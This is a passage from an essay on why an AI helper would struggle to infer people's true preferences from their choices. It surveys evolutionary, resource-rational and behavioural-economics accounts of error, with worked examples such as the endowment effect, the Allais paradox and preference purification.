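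One objection is that this confuses how something works with what it is for. A chess program only executes instructions, but that is how it finds winning moves, and perhaps people likewise pursue reproductive success by executing adaptations. We can tell the two cases apart by changing the circumstances. A good chess program still searches for winning moves when its opponent plays an opening nobody has seen before. But when reliable contraception arrived, most people did not search for new ways to have as many children as possible. They still wanted sex, affection and a certain kind of family life, and had fewer children.

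Biology therefore offers two standards of error, and they conflict. If error is measured by number of descendants, contraception is a mistake. If a mistake is a capacity's failure to do what selection shaped it to do, a couple using contraception are making none, because their desire for each other is working normally. The same is true of a man eating his third cheeseburger, whose appetite is also working normally. By this second standard, losing one's sense of taste is a fault, but most of the choices that people regret come from capacities without any fault.

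### Pleasure as a stand-in for descendants

Economists have asked why selection would produce creatures that want things other than descendants. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, survey models that compare evolution to an employer and the organism to an employee who knows more about local conditions. An inherited instruction can't specify which valley has water this year, but inherited thirst makes an animal look for it. Creatures that enjoy food, warmth and sex for their own sake will leave more descendants than creatures rewarded only for having descendants, because no animal lives long enough to learn by trial and error which of its meals led to grandchildren.

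Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, asked what form these rewards would take if feelings have a limited range and people cannot detect very small differences in them. Suppose that a forager's feelings run from 0 to 10 and that she notices only differences of 1 or more. If her happiness rises evenly as her harvest goes from 0 to 200 berries, she cannot tell apart two harvests that differ by fewer than 20. If it rises only between 90 and 110, roughly what she can expect to pick, she notices a difference of 2 and will choose better between two bushes. But the scale has to shift whenever her expectations do, so the happiness from a better harvest soon fades as she comes to expect it.

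In *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* (2011), Robson and Samuelson argue that people may also have evolved to misjudge how they will feel. A forager might hold back today if she foresaw that a big harvest would raise her expectations and make later harvests less enjoyable. If she wrongly expects the pleasure to last, she picks as much as she can.

These models suggest felt reward as another possible standard, and researchers might one day read it from reward signals in the brain. But felt reward and reproductive success conflict in the forager's case. She works harder than is good for her happiness because she overestimates how happy a big harvest will make her, and that overestimate helped her ancestors leave descendants. The models explain both her effort and her disappointment, but they don't establish whether she ought to work less.

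### Which surroundings, and which genes

Someone who accepted reproductive success as the goal would still have to choose the environment in which to measure it. Overeating today is a mistake if it makes a parent ill before the children are grown, but it was often sensible in the environment where appetite evolved, because food might be short the following week. There is also no single ancestral environment to use. Traits that a person may use together, such as colour vision, language and the ability to digest milk in adulthood, evolved at very different times and under different conditions.

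Whether an act counts as an error also depends on which genes are counted. Selection favours helping relatives because they carry copies of the same genes. According to W. D. Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help spreads if the relative's extra offspring, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, outnumber the offspring that the helper gives up. Suppose a woman forgoes one child so that her half-brother, who has the same mother, can have three more. Their relatedness is a quarter, and three times a quarter is less than one, so on average fewer copies of her genes are passed on. But a gene that she inherited from her mother has an even chance of being in her half-brother too. For that gene the relatedness is a half, and three times a half is more than one. For a gene from her father, the half-brother's extra children make up none of the loss. The act is therefore a success when judged by the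 genes from her mother and a mistake when judged by those from her father, and the theory of selection gives no reason to judge her by one set rather than the other.

In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) gave two reasons for caution about assuming that selection made people consistent, which would allow inconsistent choices to reveal mistakes whatever the goal. Selection acts on how well a rule performs in the conditions in which it evolved, so a good rule may do badly in an unusual situation such as a laboratory test. An experimenter may also misjudge the best choice because their picture of the situation is too simple.

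McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that an animal can look inconsistent while gathering food as fast as possible, because the options in front of it may indicate what it will find next. As a simplified example, suppose a bird can eat either a nut that provides 10 units of energy and takes ten minutes to open, or a berry that provides 4 units and takes two minutes. On poor ground, where the bird could otherwise gather half a unit a minute, it gives up 5 units by choosing the nut and 1 by choosing the berry. The nut is better, with a net gain of 5 units rather than 3. Now suppose that a nearly worthless seed lies beside them, and that such seeds are found only on rich ground, where the bird could gather one unit a minute. The bird now gives up 10 units by choosing the nut and 2 by choosing the berry, so the berry is better,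 with a net gain of 2 units rather than 0. The bird switches from the nut to the berry because of a seed it never eats. Theories of rational choice usually rule out such a switch, on the grounds that an option nobody takes should not affect the choice between the others.

Reproductive success is thus not a definite standard of error until someone has chosen an environment and a set of genes. A simpler reason to reject it, whichever they choose, is that a person can understand all of this biology and still not want as many descendants as possible.

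### Doing the best that a brain can do

Other researchers take people's goals as given and study how well anyone with a human brain could pursue them. Herbert Simon, who began this work in the 1950s, argued that people have too little time and computing power to find the best option, so it is sensible to take the first option that is good enough. He called this satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who hopes to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. Every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the remaining five.

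Settling for a gamble without looking for a better one seems like a mistake if looking takes no time or effort, but it may be exactly right if it does. Suppose that each gamble pays a fixed sum, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and that there is always another gamble to look at. Someone who already has an offer of r dollars gains an average of (10 − r)²/20 dollars from one more look. With an offer of $5, that is $1.25. So if the time and effort of each look are worth $1.25 to the person, they should accept anything above $5, and if they are worth 20 cents, the person should hold out for at least $8. An observer who sees someone accept $5.50 cannot tell whether they were right to stop because each look takes a lot of time and effort, or stopped too soon when each look takes little.

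Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, looked for a general standard that accounts for the time an agent needs to decide. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action immediately, which is impossible in any interesting situation because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that follows every line of play to the end will find the right move, but perhaps 10<sup>50</sup> times too late. I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that an agent should instead do the best amount of thinking before each move, but working out that amount also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

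Russell and Subramanian's solution is to judge whole programs instead of single decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its hardware could run would do better in its environment. However slow the hardware is, some program does best on it, so the standard can always be met. A bounded-optimal chess program may still lose games and sometimes make a move that a beginner would avoid, as long as no other program for the same machine would score better overall.

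Lieder and Griffiths apply the same standard to people and call the method resource-rational analysis. For a single decision, the best way of deciding is

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result of } h) - \text{cost}(h)\big]$$

Here h is a heuristic, a simple rule for reaching a decision, and H is the set of heuristics that the person's brain can carry out. The term u is the value of the result to the person, and the cost is the value of what they could have done with the same time and attention. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and childhood development have usually found a good heuristic already, so people only have to use it and don't solve this equation for each everyday decision.

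If they are right, psychology could supply much of the error model that a helper needs. An observer who knew which heuristics a person could use, and how much time and effort each one took, could infer u from the person's choices.

### Why a sensible shopper sticks near the price tag

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to the number it started from. Psychologists have often taken it as a sign that people think too little. Lieder and Griffiths describe another explanation, developed with colleagues, in which people start from the number they have, consider a series of adjustments, and stop when another adjustment would reduce the error too little to justify the time it takes.

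Suppose a man sees a coat priced at £250 and would value it at £150 if he could think about it for ever. His estimate starts at £250, and each step of thought halves its distance from £150. Each step costs him £1 worth of time, and each pound of error costs him 20p on average. After three steps his estimate is £12.50 too high, and his total cost is £5.50. A fourth step leaves it £6.25 too high and brings the total down to £5.25, but a fifth would raise the total to about £5.63. So he should stop after four steps and value the coat at £156.25. If the coat had been priced at £50, he should have stopped at £143.75.

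Unlike an account based on a fixed defect of reasoning, this one predicts that the man's error will depend on how much time and accuracy matter to him. If he is in a hurry and each step costs him £4, he should stop after two steps and value the coat at £175. If errors matter more to him, he should take more steps and end up closer to £150.

By the resource-rational standard, the man has done nothing wrong. But a helper with a fast computer could still improve his decision by telling him that the coat is worth £150 to him, because the extra thinking takes the helper almost no effort. The helper therefore needs to know what the man would value if thinking took no effort, and doesn't always need to find a fault.

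### Deriving the Boltzmann formula from a cost of thinking

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) derive the Boltzmann formula from the assumption that thinking uses resources. They consider someone who starts with a probability p₀(x) of choosing each option x, perhaps out of habit, and for whom changing those probabilities takes resources.

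They assume that the cost of narrowing things down to some outcome depends only on how probable the outcome was, that less probable outcomes cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Narrowing eight equally likely options to one, for example, takes three halvings, and so costs three times as much as narrowing two to one. Only a logarithm behaves this way, so the cost has to be −(1/β) log p, where 1/β is the price of a unit of information. The person then looks for the probabilities p that maximise

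$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\Big[\,U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\Big]$$

Here U(x) is the value of option x to the person. Averaged over the options, the logarithmic term is the price of moving from the starting probabilities to p. To find the maximum, define

$$p^{*}(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}$$

where Z is whatever number makes these probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for U(x) gives U(x) = (1/β)[log(p\*(x)/p₀(x)) + log Z]. Putting this into J gives

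$$J(p) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p^{*}(x)}$$

The remaining sum is zero when p equals p\* and positive otherwise, so when β is positive, the person can do no better than p\*. If all the options start out equally likely, p₀ cancels and p\* is given by the Boltzmann formula.

Suppose cake is worth 1 more than fruit to a man, β is 1, and he starts at even odds. If he always picks cake, he gains 1, but thinking takes away 0.69, which leaves 0.31. If he tosses a coin, he gains 0.5 and does no thinking. If he picks cake 73% of the time, he gains 0.73 and thinking takes away 0.11, which leaves 0.62, the most he can get. On this account, he makes no error when he occasionally picks fruit, because picking cake more often would take more effort than the extra cake is worth.

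The derivation also gives a reason to exclude the perverse man who leans towards whatever he wants least. Ortega and Braun point out that a very negative β describes a perfectly "anti-rational" person, who always picks the worst option. But a negative β implies that people gain from thinking itself, and p\* then minimises J instead of maximising it, so the perverse man isn't boundedly optimal.

### How much the theory leaves open

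The starting probabilities p₀ help explain repeated mistakes. Suppose that the man still likes cake better by 1 and that β is still 1, but that habit gives him a 90% starting probability of picking fruit. Under the formula, he then picks cake only 23% of the time. An observer who didn't know about the habit and assumed even odds would conclude that he liked fruit better by about 1.2.

The same flexibility lets the formula fit any behaviour, whatever preferences we assume. For any preferences U and any choice probabilities p, we can set p₀(x) proportional to p(x)e<sup>−βU(x)</sup>. The two exponentials then cancel, and the formula gives p as the best that the person can do, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem. For example, it can describe someone who loathes cake but eats it every night as perfectly resource-rational, with a very strong habit of eating cake.

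Assumptions about the brain's architecture affect what counts as an error just as much. A machine that can run only one program is bounded-optimal when it runs that program, whatever the program does. Less extreme assumptions also matter, since the shopper's bias is optimal only if stepwise adjustment is all he can do. If he could notice that his first step took him from £250 to £200 and that each step halves the remaining distance, he could go straight to £150, and stopping at £156.25 would be a mistake.

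Researchers also have to choose the costs. Ortega and Braun compare setting a coin to heads with turning a train to face north. If both positions were equally likely beforehand, each action fixes one bit of information, but turning the train takes far more work. Their theory therefore gives the form of the cost but not the amount per bit. Researchers can also choose a different form. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) treats the logarithmic cost as one important case of a more general theory. If the cost instead rose with the square of the distance from even odds, scaled so that the man still picked cake 73% of the time, doubling his preference for cake would raise that to 96%, compared with 88% under the logarithmic cost.

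Whether behaviour is optimal also depends on the environment. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected to resource-rational analysis on the grounds that many failures of human memory are not inevitable results of limited neural capacity. Lieder and Griffiths agreed, but replied that memory may be optimal for problems that mattered during evolution, such as finding one's way, and not for memorising ten-digit numbers. That may be true, but it again raises the question of which environment counts. Armstrong and Mindermann allowed that many biases could in theory be recast as optimal in some ancestral environment, but thought this extremely difficult to do in practice. They also objected that this approach wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals.

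For goal inference, the most serious gap is that the utility function u has to be specified in advance. The older method that Lieder and Griffiths extend starts by specifying the goals of the system under study, and theirs starts by specifying the problem the system solves. Psychologists can often do this because they know what they paid people to do, but a helper has to find out the goals. Lieder and Griffiths strongly agreed with other researchers that their method needs a principled account of where the utility function comes from.

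### Measuring the limits

Lieder and Griffiths know that careless assumptions about limits could excuse irrational behaviour. They answer that the brain's limits are real and measurable. Researchers can test working memory, time mental operations, and measure how fast nerves conduct signals. One such measurement suggests the brain has only enough energy to keep about 1% of its neurons substantially active at once. Where researchers have to estimate a limit from behaviour, Lieder and Griffiths want them to test the resulting model on phenomena it was not built to explain. They say the model can serve as a standard for judging people only once independent evidence has established the limits.

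This reply has some force, because the method has made predictions that could have proved false. Researchers had a computer search for the best way to choose between bets when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others. It found a previously undescribed strategy, which is to look only at what each bet pays for the most likely outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this strategy for bets of that kind. The method also reveals errors in how people decide. In a planning task, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and their choices matched the best strategy about 55% of the time. When people judge which way a crowd of dots is moving, they gather more evidence than is worthwhile, though psychologists had often criticized people for deciding too quickly.

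Other behaviour looks harder to explain by limited resources. Critics point to belief polarisation, in which evidence against a cherished belief makes people hold it more strongly. Strengthening a belief when the evidence counts against it does not obviously save time or energy.

People's limits are also hard to measure in practice. Lieder and Griffiths concede that poor performance may result from a limit, a bad strategy or both, and they agree with a commentator that assuming bounded optimality helps to tell these apart. That assumption may be reasonable for a psychologist who wants to discover how memory works, but it doesn't help to find mistakes. A researcher who infers people's limits by assuming that they perform as well as those limits allow cannot then discover that they perform worse.

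Measurements of a person's cognitive limits could still settle some cases. The student who finishes every paper late would need little extra effort to double her estimate of how long the next one will take. If she wants to finish on time, the effort of thinking hardly justifies ten late papers in a row. But if she likes working through the night, the late papers aren't errors, and measuring her memory or her nerves won't show whether she wants to finish on time.

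### The missing digit of pi

A reader of Christiano's essay suggested treating people as optimisers with limited time. If someone can choose whether to shoot their own foot off and chooses not to, an observer can conclude that they value their feet. Now suppose that someone else will shoot their foot off unless they correctly say whether a very distant digit of pi is even, and they get it wrong. An observer who assumed that people always act optimally would have to conclude that they like to lose a foot when asked a mathematical question, whereas one who knew that their computing power was limited would conclude that the question was too hard.

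One reader proposed modelling people as AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that chooses as well as it can within fixed limits on the length and running time of its programs. A machine trying to infer a person's goals would test many combinations of goals and limits against the person's behaviour, favouring simple goals. Easy decisions would count for more than hard ones as evidence of those goals. Another reader thought the idea could also account for some inconsistent choices, since it takes effort to work out what one's future self will want.

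The proposer admitted that AIXI-tl probably makes different mistakes from people, and offered it only as an illustration. Christiano agreed that one should model a person as some kind of bounded agent, and said the question was how. The proposer then sketched a version that assigned a starting probability to every pair of goal and bounded optimiser, and conceded that much of the solution was assumed in the choice of those probabilities. Christiano regarded removing that assumption as the open problem, and was pessimistic about solving it.

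The example works because it involves a difficult calculation, but many human mistakes do not. Anyone can work out that a third slice of cake is too much, so an observer who attributed mistakes only to difficult calculations would conclude that a man who eats it wants it. People are also very good at some tasks that require enormous computation, such as recognising a friend in a crowd. Identifying which decisions are hard for a person therefore requires knowledge of how human brains in particular work, not just a general limit on computing time.

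### Four acts under four standards

The table applies the standards to ordinary cases of four acts. Reproductive success means the number of descendants in today's surroundings. Felt reward means pleasure and discomfort over a whole life. Resource rationality means that a person makes the best use of a limited brain in pursuing their own goals. Reflective endorsement means that the person would stand by the act after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. Christiano's process of guided deliberation resembles this last standard.

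The verdicts in the table are judgements about typical cases, and any of them could differ for a particular person. For instance, giving to strangers might increase someone's number of descendants if it earned them a good reputation among people who could help their family, so the table assumes an anonymous gift to somebody far away. No act gets the same verdict under all four standards. For contraception and giving, resource rationality gives no verdict unless we already know what the person wants, which is what a helper was trying to find out.

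| Act | Reproductive success | Felt reward | Resource rationality | Reflective endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Mistake, if it means fewer descendants | No mistake, if the couple are happier with fewer children | Depends on how many children they want | Usually no mistake |
| Overeating | Mistake, if it harms fertility or the care of children | Pleasant at the time, but a mistake if the later discomfort is greater | Mistake if the person wants to be healthy and could resist at little cost | Usually a mistake |
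| Anchoring on a price | Too small a loss to matter in most cases | No mistake, if the buyer stays pleased with the purchase | No mistake, if more thought would cost more than it saved | Mistake, once the buyer learns that the number was irrelevant |
| Giving to strangers | Mistake | No mistake, if giving feels better than spending the money | Depends on how much the giver cares about strangers | Usually no mistake, though the giver may wish they had chosen another cause |

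## Choice experiments that reveal inconsistency but not which choice is wrong

Researchers can also look for mistakes by comparing a person's choices with one another. If someone values an object at $7 in one setting and $3 in another, and nothing they care about differs, at least one valuation seems wrong. An observer can notice the conflict without knowing what evolution selected for, how much effort thinking takes, or what the person wants. Economists and psychologists have found many such conflicts, and three of the best known involve mugs, snacks and gambles.

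### Mugs

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, randomly divided 77 students into sellers, buyers and choosers. They gave each seller a coffee mug and asked whether the seller would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. Buyers said whether they would buy a mug at each price. Choosers started with nothing and chose, at each price, between receiving a mug and receiving that amount in cash. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87.

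Sellers and choosers had the same options. At a price of $5, each could leave with a mug or with $5, but the typical seller kept the mug and the typical chooser took the cash. The sellers were no richer, because any chooser could have taken a mug instead. Confusion about the procedure probably doesn't explain the difference either. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 59 students traded imaginary tokens with stated cash values and made 29 of the 31 trades that economic theory predicted. When the same students then traded mugs, they made only six of the expected 14 or 15 trades.

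The usual explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and that sellers think of the mug as something they might lose. This explains both valuations but gives no reason to prefer either. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the gap may seem irrational, but we cannot tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

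The buyers and choosers valued the mug almost equally, but neither group owned one, so we would expect them to agree even if not owning a mug made people undervalue it. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the sellers were wrong. Perhaps neither valuation is a mistake. If giving up a mug really is unpleasant, $7.12 may be a fair price for the mug and the unpleasantness together. To find out, a researcher would need to know how bad sellers feel afterwards and for how long, which the prices don't show.

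### Snacks

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. The menu included healthy snacks, such as apples, and unhealthy ones, such as Mars bars. Some workers chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, and delivery times varied in the same way. Among workers due to receive their snack late in the afternoon, 78% of those who chose while hungry asked for something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who chose after lunch. For deliveries after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%.

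Today's hunger will be gone in a week, so it seems a poor reason to order a different snack. One explanation is that hunger tempts people to act against their considered wish to eat well, so the extra orders for Mars bars are the mistakes. Another is that people predict next week's appetite from today's. If so, workers who chose while hungry correctly foresaw what they would want late in the afternoon, and some who chose after lunch ordered an apple by mistake.

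Both explanations fit all four percentages, but they imply opposite advice about late-afternoon deliveries. A helper who blamed temptation would replace some of the Mars bars with apples, while one who blamed poor prediction would do the reverse.

### Gambles

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a puzzle in which people seem to treat risk inconsistently. In the version that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), there are two choices:

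- Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Gamble 3 gives an 11% chance of $500,000 and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let u be the value of $500,000 to a person and U the value of $2,500,000, and count nothing as zero. Preferring Gamble 1 then means that

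$$u > 0.10\,U + 0.89\,u, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u > 0.10\,U$$

But preferring Gamble 4 means that 0.10U > 0.11u. No values of u and U satisfy both inequalities.

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller prizes. In the first choice, 82% preferred a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Most people (61%) had both preferences, which conflict in the same way.

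Savage's own axioms imply expected utility theory, yet he too at first preferred Gambles 1 and 4. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided every gamble:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

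In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either gamble, so Savage concluded that they should not affect the decision. Without them, both choices are between a certain $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain sum, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues reply that Savage settled the conflict by consulting one more preference, one he happened to feel more confident about. Someone else might feel most confident about preferring Gamble 4 and decide that picking Gamble 1 had been an overreaction to a 1% risk. A third person might keep both original preferences and reject the theory. If she chose Gamble 2 and drew ticket 1, she would know she had turned down a guaranteed half a million dollars, and her disappointment would be a real consequence that the table leaves out.

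In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether people agree once they understand the issue. They gave students the Allais gambles and written arguments for and against Savage's principle. Many students still violated the principle after reading the case for it. Armstrong and Mindermann cited this study as evidence that people disagree about what is rational. An observer who defined a person's true preference as the one they hold after reflection would therefore have to decide which arguments the person should hear, and would still get different answers from different people.

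### Whether an experiment can show irrationality at all

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show that people are fundamentally irrational. He held that a theory of good reasoning can only be tested against ordinary people's considered intuitions about particular cases. Psychologists rely on the same intuitions to describe people's underlying ability to reason, much as linguists work out a speaker's grammar from the sentences the speaker accepts. Cohen concluded that the theory of how people should reason must agree with the description of their basic ability. He attributed participants' bad answers to passing illusions, a lack of education, or an experimenter using the wrong standard.

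Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already published what became the main reply to Cohen in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980), and Stich later used it against him. Many people believe that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads, and some might still believe it after careful thought. If considered intuitions set the standard, those who still believe it would be reasoning correctly, which is absurd. Cohen's defenders can say that the belief would not survive a proper understanding of coins, but then they have to say what counts as proper, and they are no longer relying on whatever intuitions people happen to have.

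Cohen accepted that people slip up, so even if he was right, they would still need help. But a helper trying to correct Savage couldn't tell from Cohen's argument whether the slip was preferring Gamble 1 or preferring Gamble 4.

### Paying too much for the same electricity

Sometimes people can agree on which choice is wrong. In some countries, competing companies sell households the same electricity or gas on different tariffs. Chris Wilson and Catherine Waddams Price (2010) found in *Do Consumers Switch to the Best Supplier?* that some British households that changed electricity supplier purely to save money ended up paying more. Infante and colleagues, who doubt most claims to have found mistakes, accept that it is reasonable to call such choices mistakes.

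Choices between electricity tariffs can be judged by a standard that comes from outside the choices. For a given amount of electricity, anyone can rank the tariffs by price, and it is safe to assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing. This is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because behaviour alone could not rule out that a household prefers to pay more. But the assumption is simple and applies to millions of bills. No such ranking exists for apples and Mars bars, or for a mug and $5.

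### Recovering preferences from conflicting choices

Many economists have tried to extend this success to harder cases. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and take that as the person's true preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler gave a popular version in *Nudge* (2008), where bad decisions are those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

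*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, 2009) proposes a more cautious method. It separates the options a person has from the conditions surrounding the choice, such as how a shop displays its goods. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Someone whose valuations of the mug match the two medians prefers the mug to $2 whether she is selling or choosing, and prefers $9 to the mug either way, so the rule ranks the mug between $2 and $9. The rule doesn't rank the mug against $5, because her choice there depends on whether she already owns the mug.

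Bernheim and Rangel also discard choices the person made while confused. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes Bernheim's later test for this. The person must have misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information they had, and must otherwise have chosen something else. This test could discard the choice of a household that misread a tariff it had in front of it. It does not seem to discard either of the conflicting choices made by the students with mugs, because they knew what a mug and $5 were.

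The method requires someone to decide which conditions are irrelevant. It also assumes that choices are correct when nothing contradicts them and the person shows no sign of confusion. A student who finishes every paper late, whatever the circumstances, therefore counts as preferring to be late unless someone can show that she misunderstood her options. The method also detects no error in the Allais choices, because people choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and separately between Gambles 3 and 4, so they never reverse a choice between the same two options. These choices conflict only if we add Savage's principle.

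In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2007) use bets to infer what people believe and identify mistaken beliefs. They assume that people prefer more money to less and want the best possible chance of getting it. Suppose a fair coin has just come up heads three times. A woman would rather bet on tails to win £10 than take a lottery with a 55% chance of £10, but she would choose a lottery with a 65% chance over the bet. She seems to think the probability of tails is between 55% and 65%. Since it is really 50%, the economist concludes that she would have chosen the 55% lottery had she known this, and so should have taken it.

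The inference fails if she enjoys betting on tails, so an observer using this method has to assume what she wants in order to discover what she believes. The method can be very useful where that assumption is safe. For example, an observer could offer the student with the late papers bets on when she will finish. If she kept losing money by betting on an early date, that would be good evidence that she misjudged her time, and evidence against the theory that she had planned to be late. But the method reveals little when people's beliefs are correct, as in the Allais experiments, where the experimenter tells participants every probability.

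Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start from people whose choices do not depend on how someone presents the options. Suppose a firm asks half its staff, picked at random, to tick a box if they want to join a pension scheme, and asks the other half to tick a box if they want to stay out. In the first group 40% join, and in the second 90% do. If the presentation only ever pushes people towards the default, then about 40% of staff would join under either form, 10% would stay out under either, and 50% would accept whichever default they were given. Among those who choose consistently, the share who want to join is

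$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.10} = 80\%$$

This calculation assumes that the consistent choosers know what is good for them, and it doesn't measure what the other half of the staff want. The share of all staff who would be better off in the scheme could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. To narrow this range, an economist has to assume something about how the two halves' preferences are related. If they are the same, for example, the share is 80% for all staff. But people who accept the default might have less money to spare, and so better reasons to stay out. Goldin and Reck suggest ways to adjust for such differences using what the researcher can observe about each worker. Even a perfect adjustment gives only a percentage, so a helper still couldn't tell from it whether a particular worker who accepted the default wanted a pension.

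### A customer who reasons perfectly

Infante and colleagues think that preference purification rests on a mistaken picture of the mind, in which every person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Economists then try to see through the shell. No economist believes in the inner agent literally, but Infante and colleagues object that the method works only if people have a hidden ability to form consistent preferences, and that psychologists have found no evidence of one. Psychologists can explain why a prominent display attracts customers by explaining how attention works, and labelling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation.

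Infante and colleagues test the idea on an example from Sunstein and Thaler, in which cafeteria customers tend to choose whatever food is displayed most prominently. One customer, Joe, takes the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when that is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published knowledge. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal what Joe really wants.

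SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he has to weigh health against enjoyment, and there may be no correct way to do that. He also feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front. If his reasoning leaves the choice open, Infante and colleagues can see no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following that inclination. So he might switch between cake and fruit as Joe does, without making any mistake.

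Someone might object that a perfect reasoner would settle on one ranking and stick to it, because otherwise others could exploit him. If Joe will pay a penny to swap for whichever food is at the front, a dishonest waiter could keep moving the plates and collecting pennies. This objection may be right about Joe, but it applies less to the students who asked for more to give up a mug than they would pay to get one. And as Thoma observes, if SuperReasoner has to pick a ranking arbitrarily, his ranking is not evidence about Joe. If he chose fruit by tossing a coin, the result of the toss would be a helper's only reason to give Joe fruit.

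The thought experiment shows that consistent preferences need not exist in every case, but not that they rarely exist, because it assumes that reasoning leaves the matter open. If Joe had diabetes and wanted above all to avoid going blind, SuperReasoner would easily choose the fruit.

Infante and colleagues apply the same criticism to a proposal by Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker, who imagine a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments, but the answers conflict. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose estimating how far the patient's choices depart from expected utility theory and correcting for this, as if the patient had misjudged the probabilities. But someone who makes the Allais choices has not misjudged the probabilities. If you tell him that an outcome has a 1% chance and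 then ask him its chance, he will say 1%. Infante and colleagues would accept the same calculation as a way of tidying the data for a doctor who has to decide, if nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really preferred.

### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman replied that purification does not need an inner rational agent who has already ranked the options. He described a person who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Anyone who knows these ordinary facts about his psychology can tell that health matters more to him than sweets, and so that he would choose fruit over cake if he were fully rational.

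Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict about keeping their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but if he found in the cafeteria that he had brought only enough money for fruit, he would regret that too. His regrets, like his choices, depend on what he is attending to. Asking him which situation shows his true self would not help either, because his answer might depend on where he was when asked.

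The student's regret at not starting her paper sooner raises the same difficulty. But Infante and colleagues changed Hausman's example to answer it. Hausman's verdict seems right for a man who regrets every binge and never regrets having missed a cake. Their Joe is a different case, and their verdict seems right for him. A helper could partly tell the two men apart by asking about regrets on many occasions, but it would still be assuming that persistent regrets deserve more weight than the choices themselves.

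Hausman also suggested that experimenters could find out what people prefer by offering them options in an unbiased setting. Infante and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify such a setting. To learn which of two options a person prefers, an experimenter can ask her to choose between them, or ask how much money each is worth to her and compare the amounts. Neither method seems biased, but for some pairs of options the two methods systematically produce opposite rankings, which psychologists call preference reversal.

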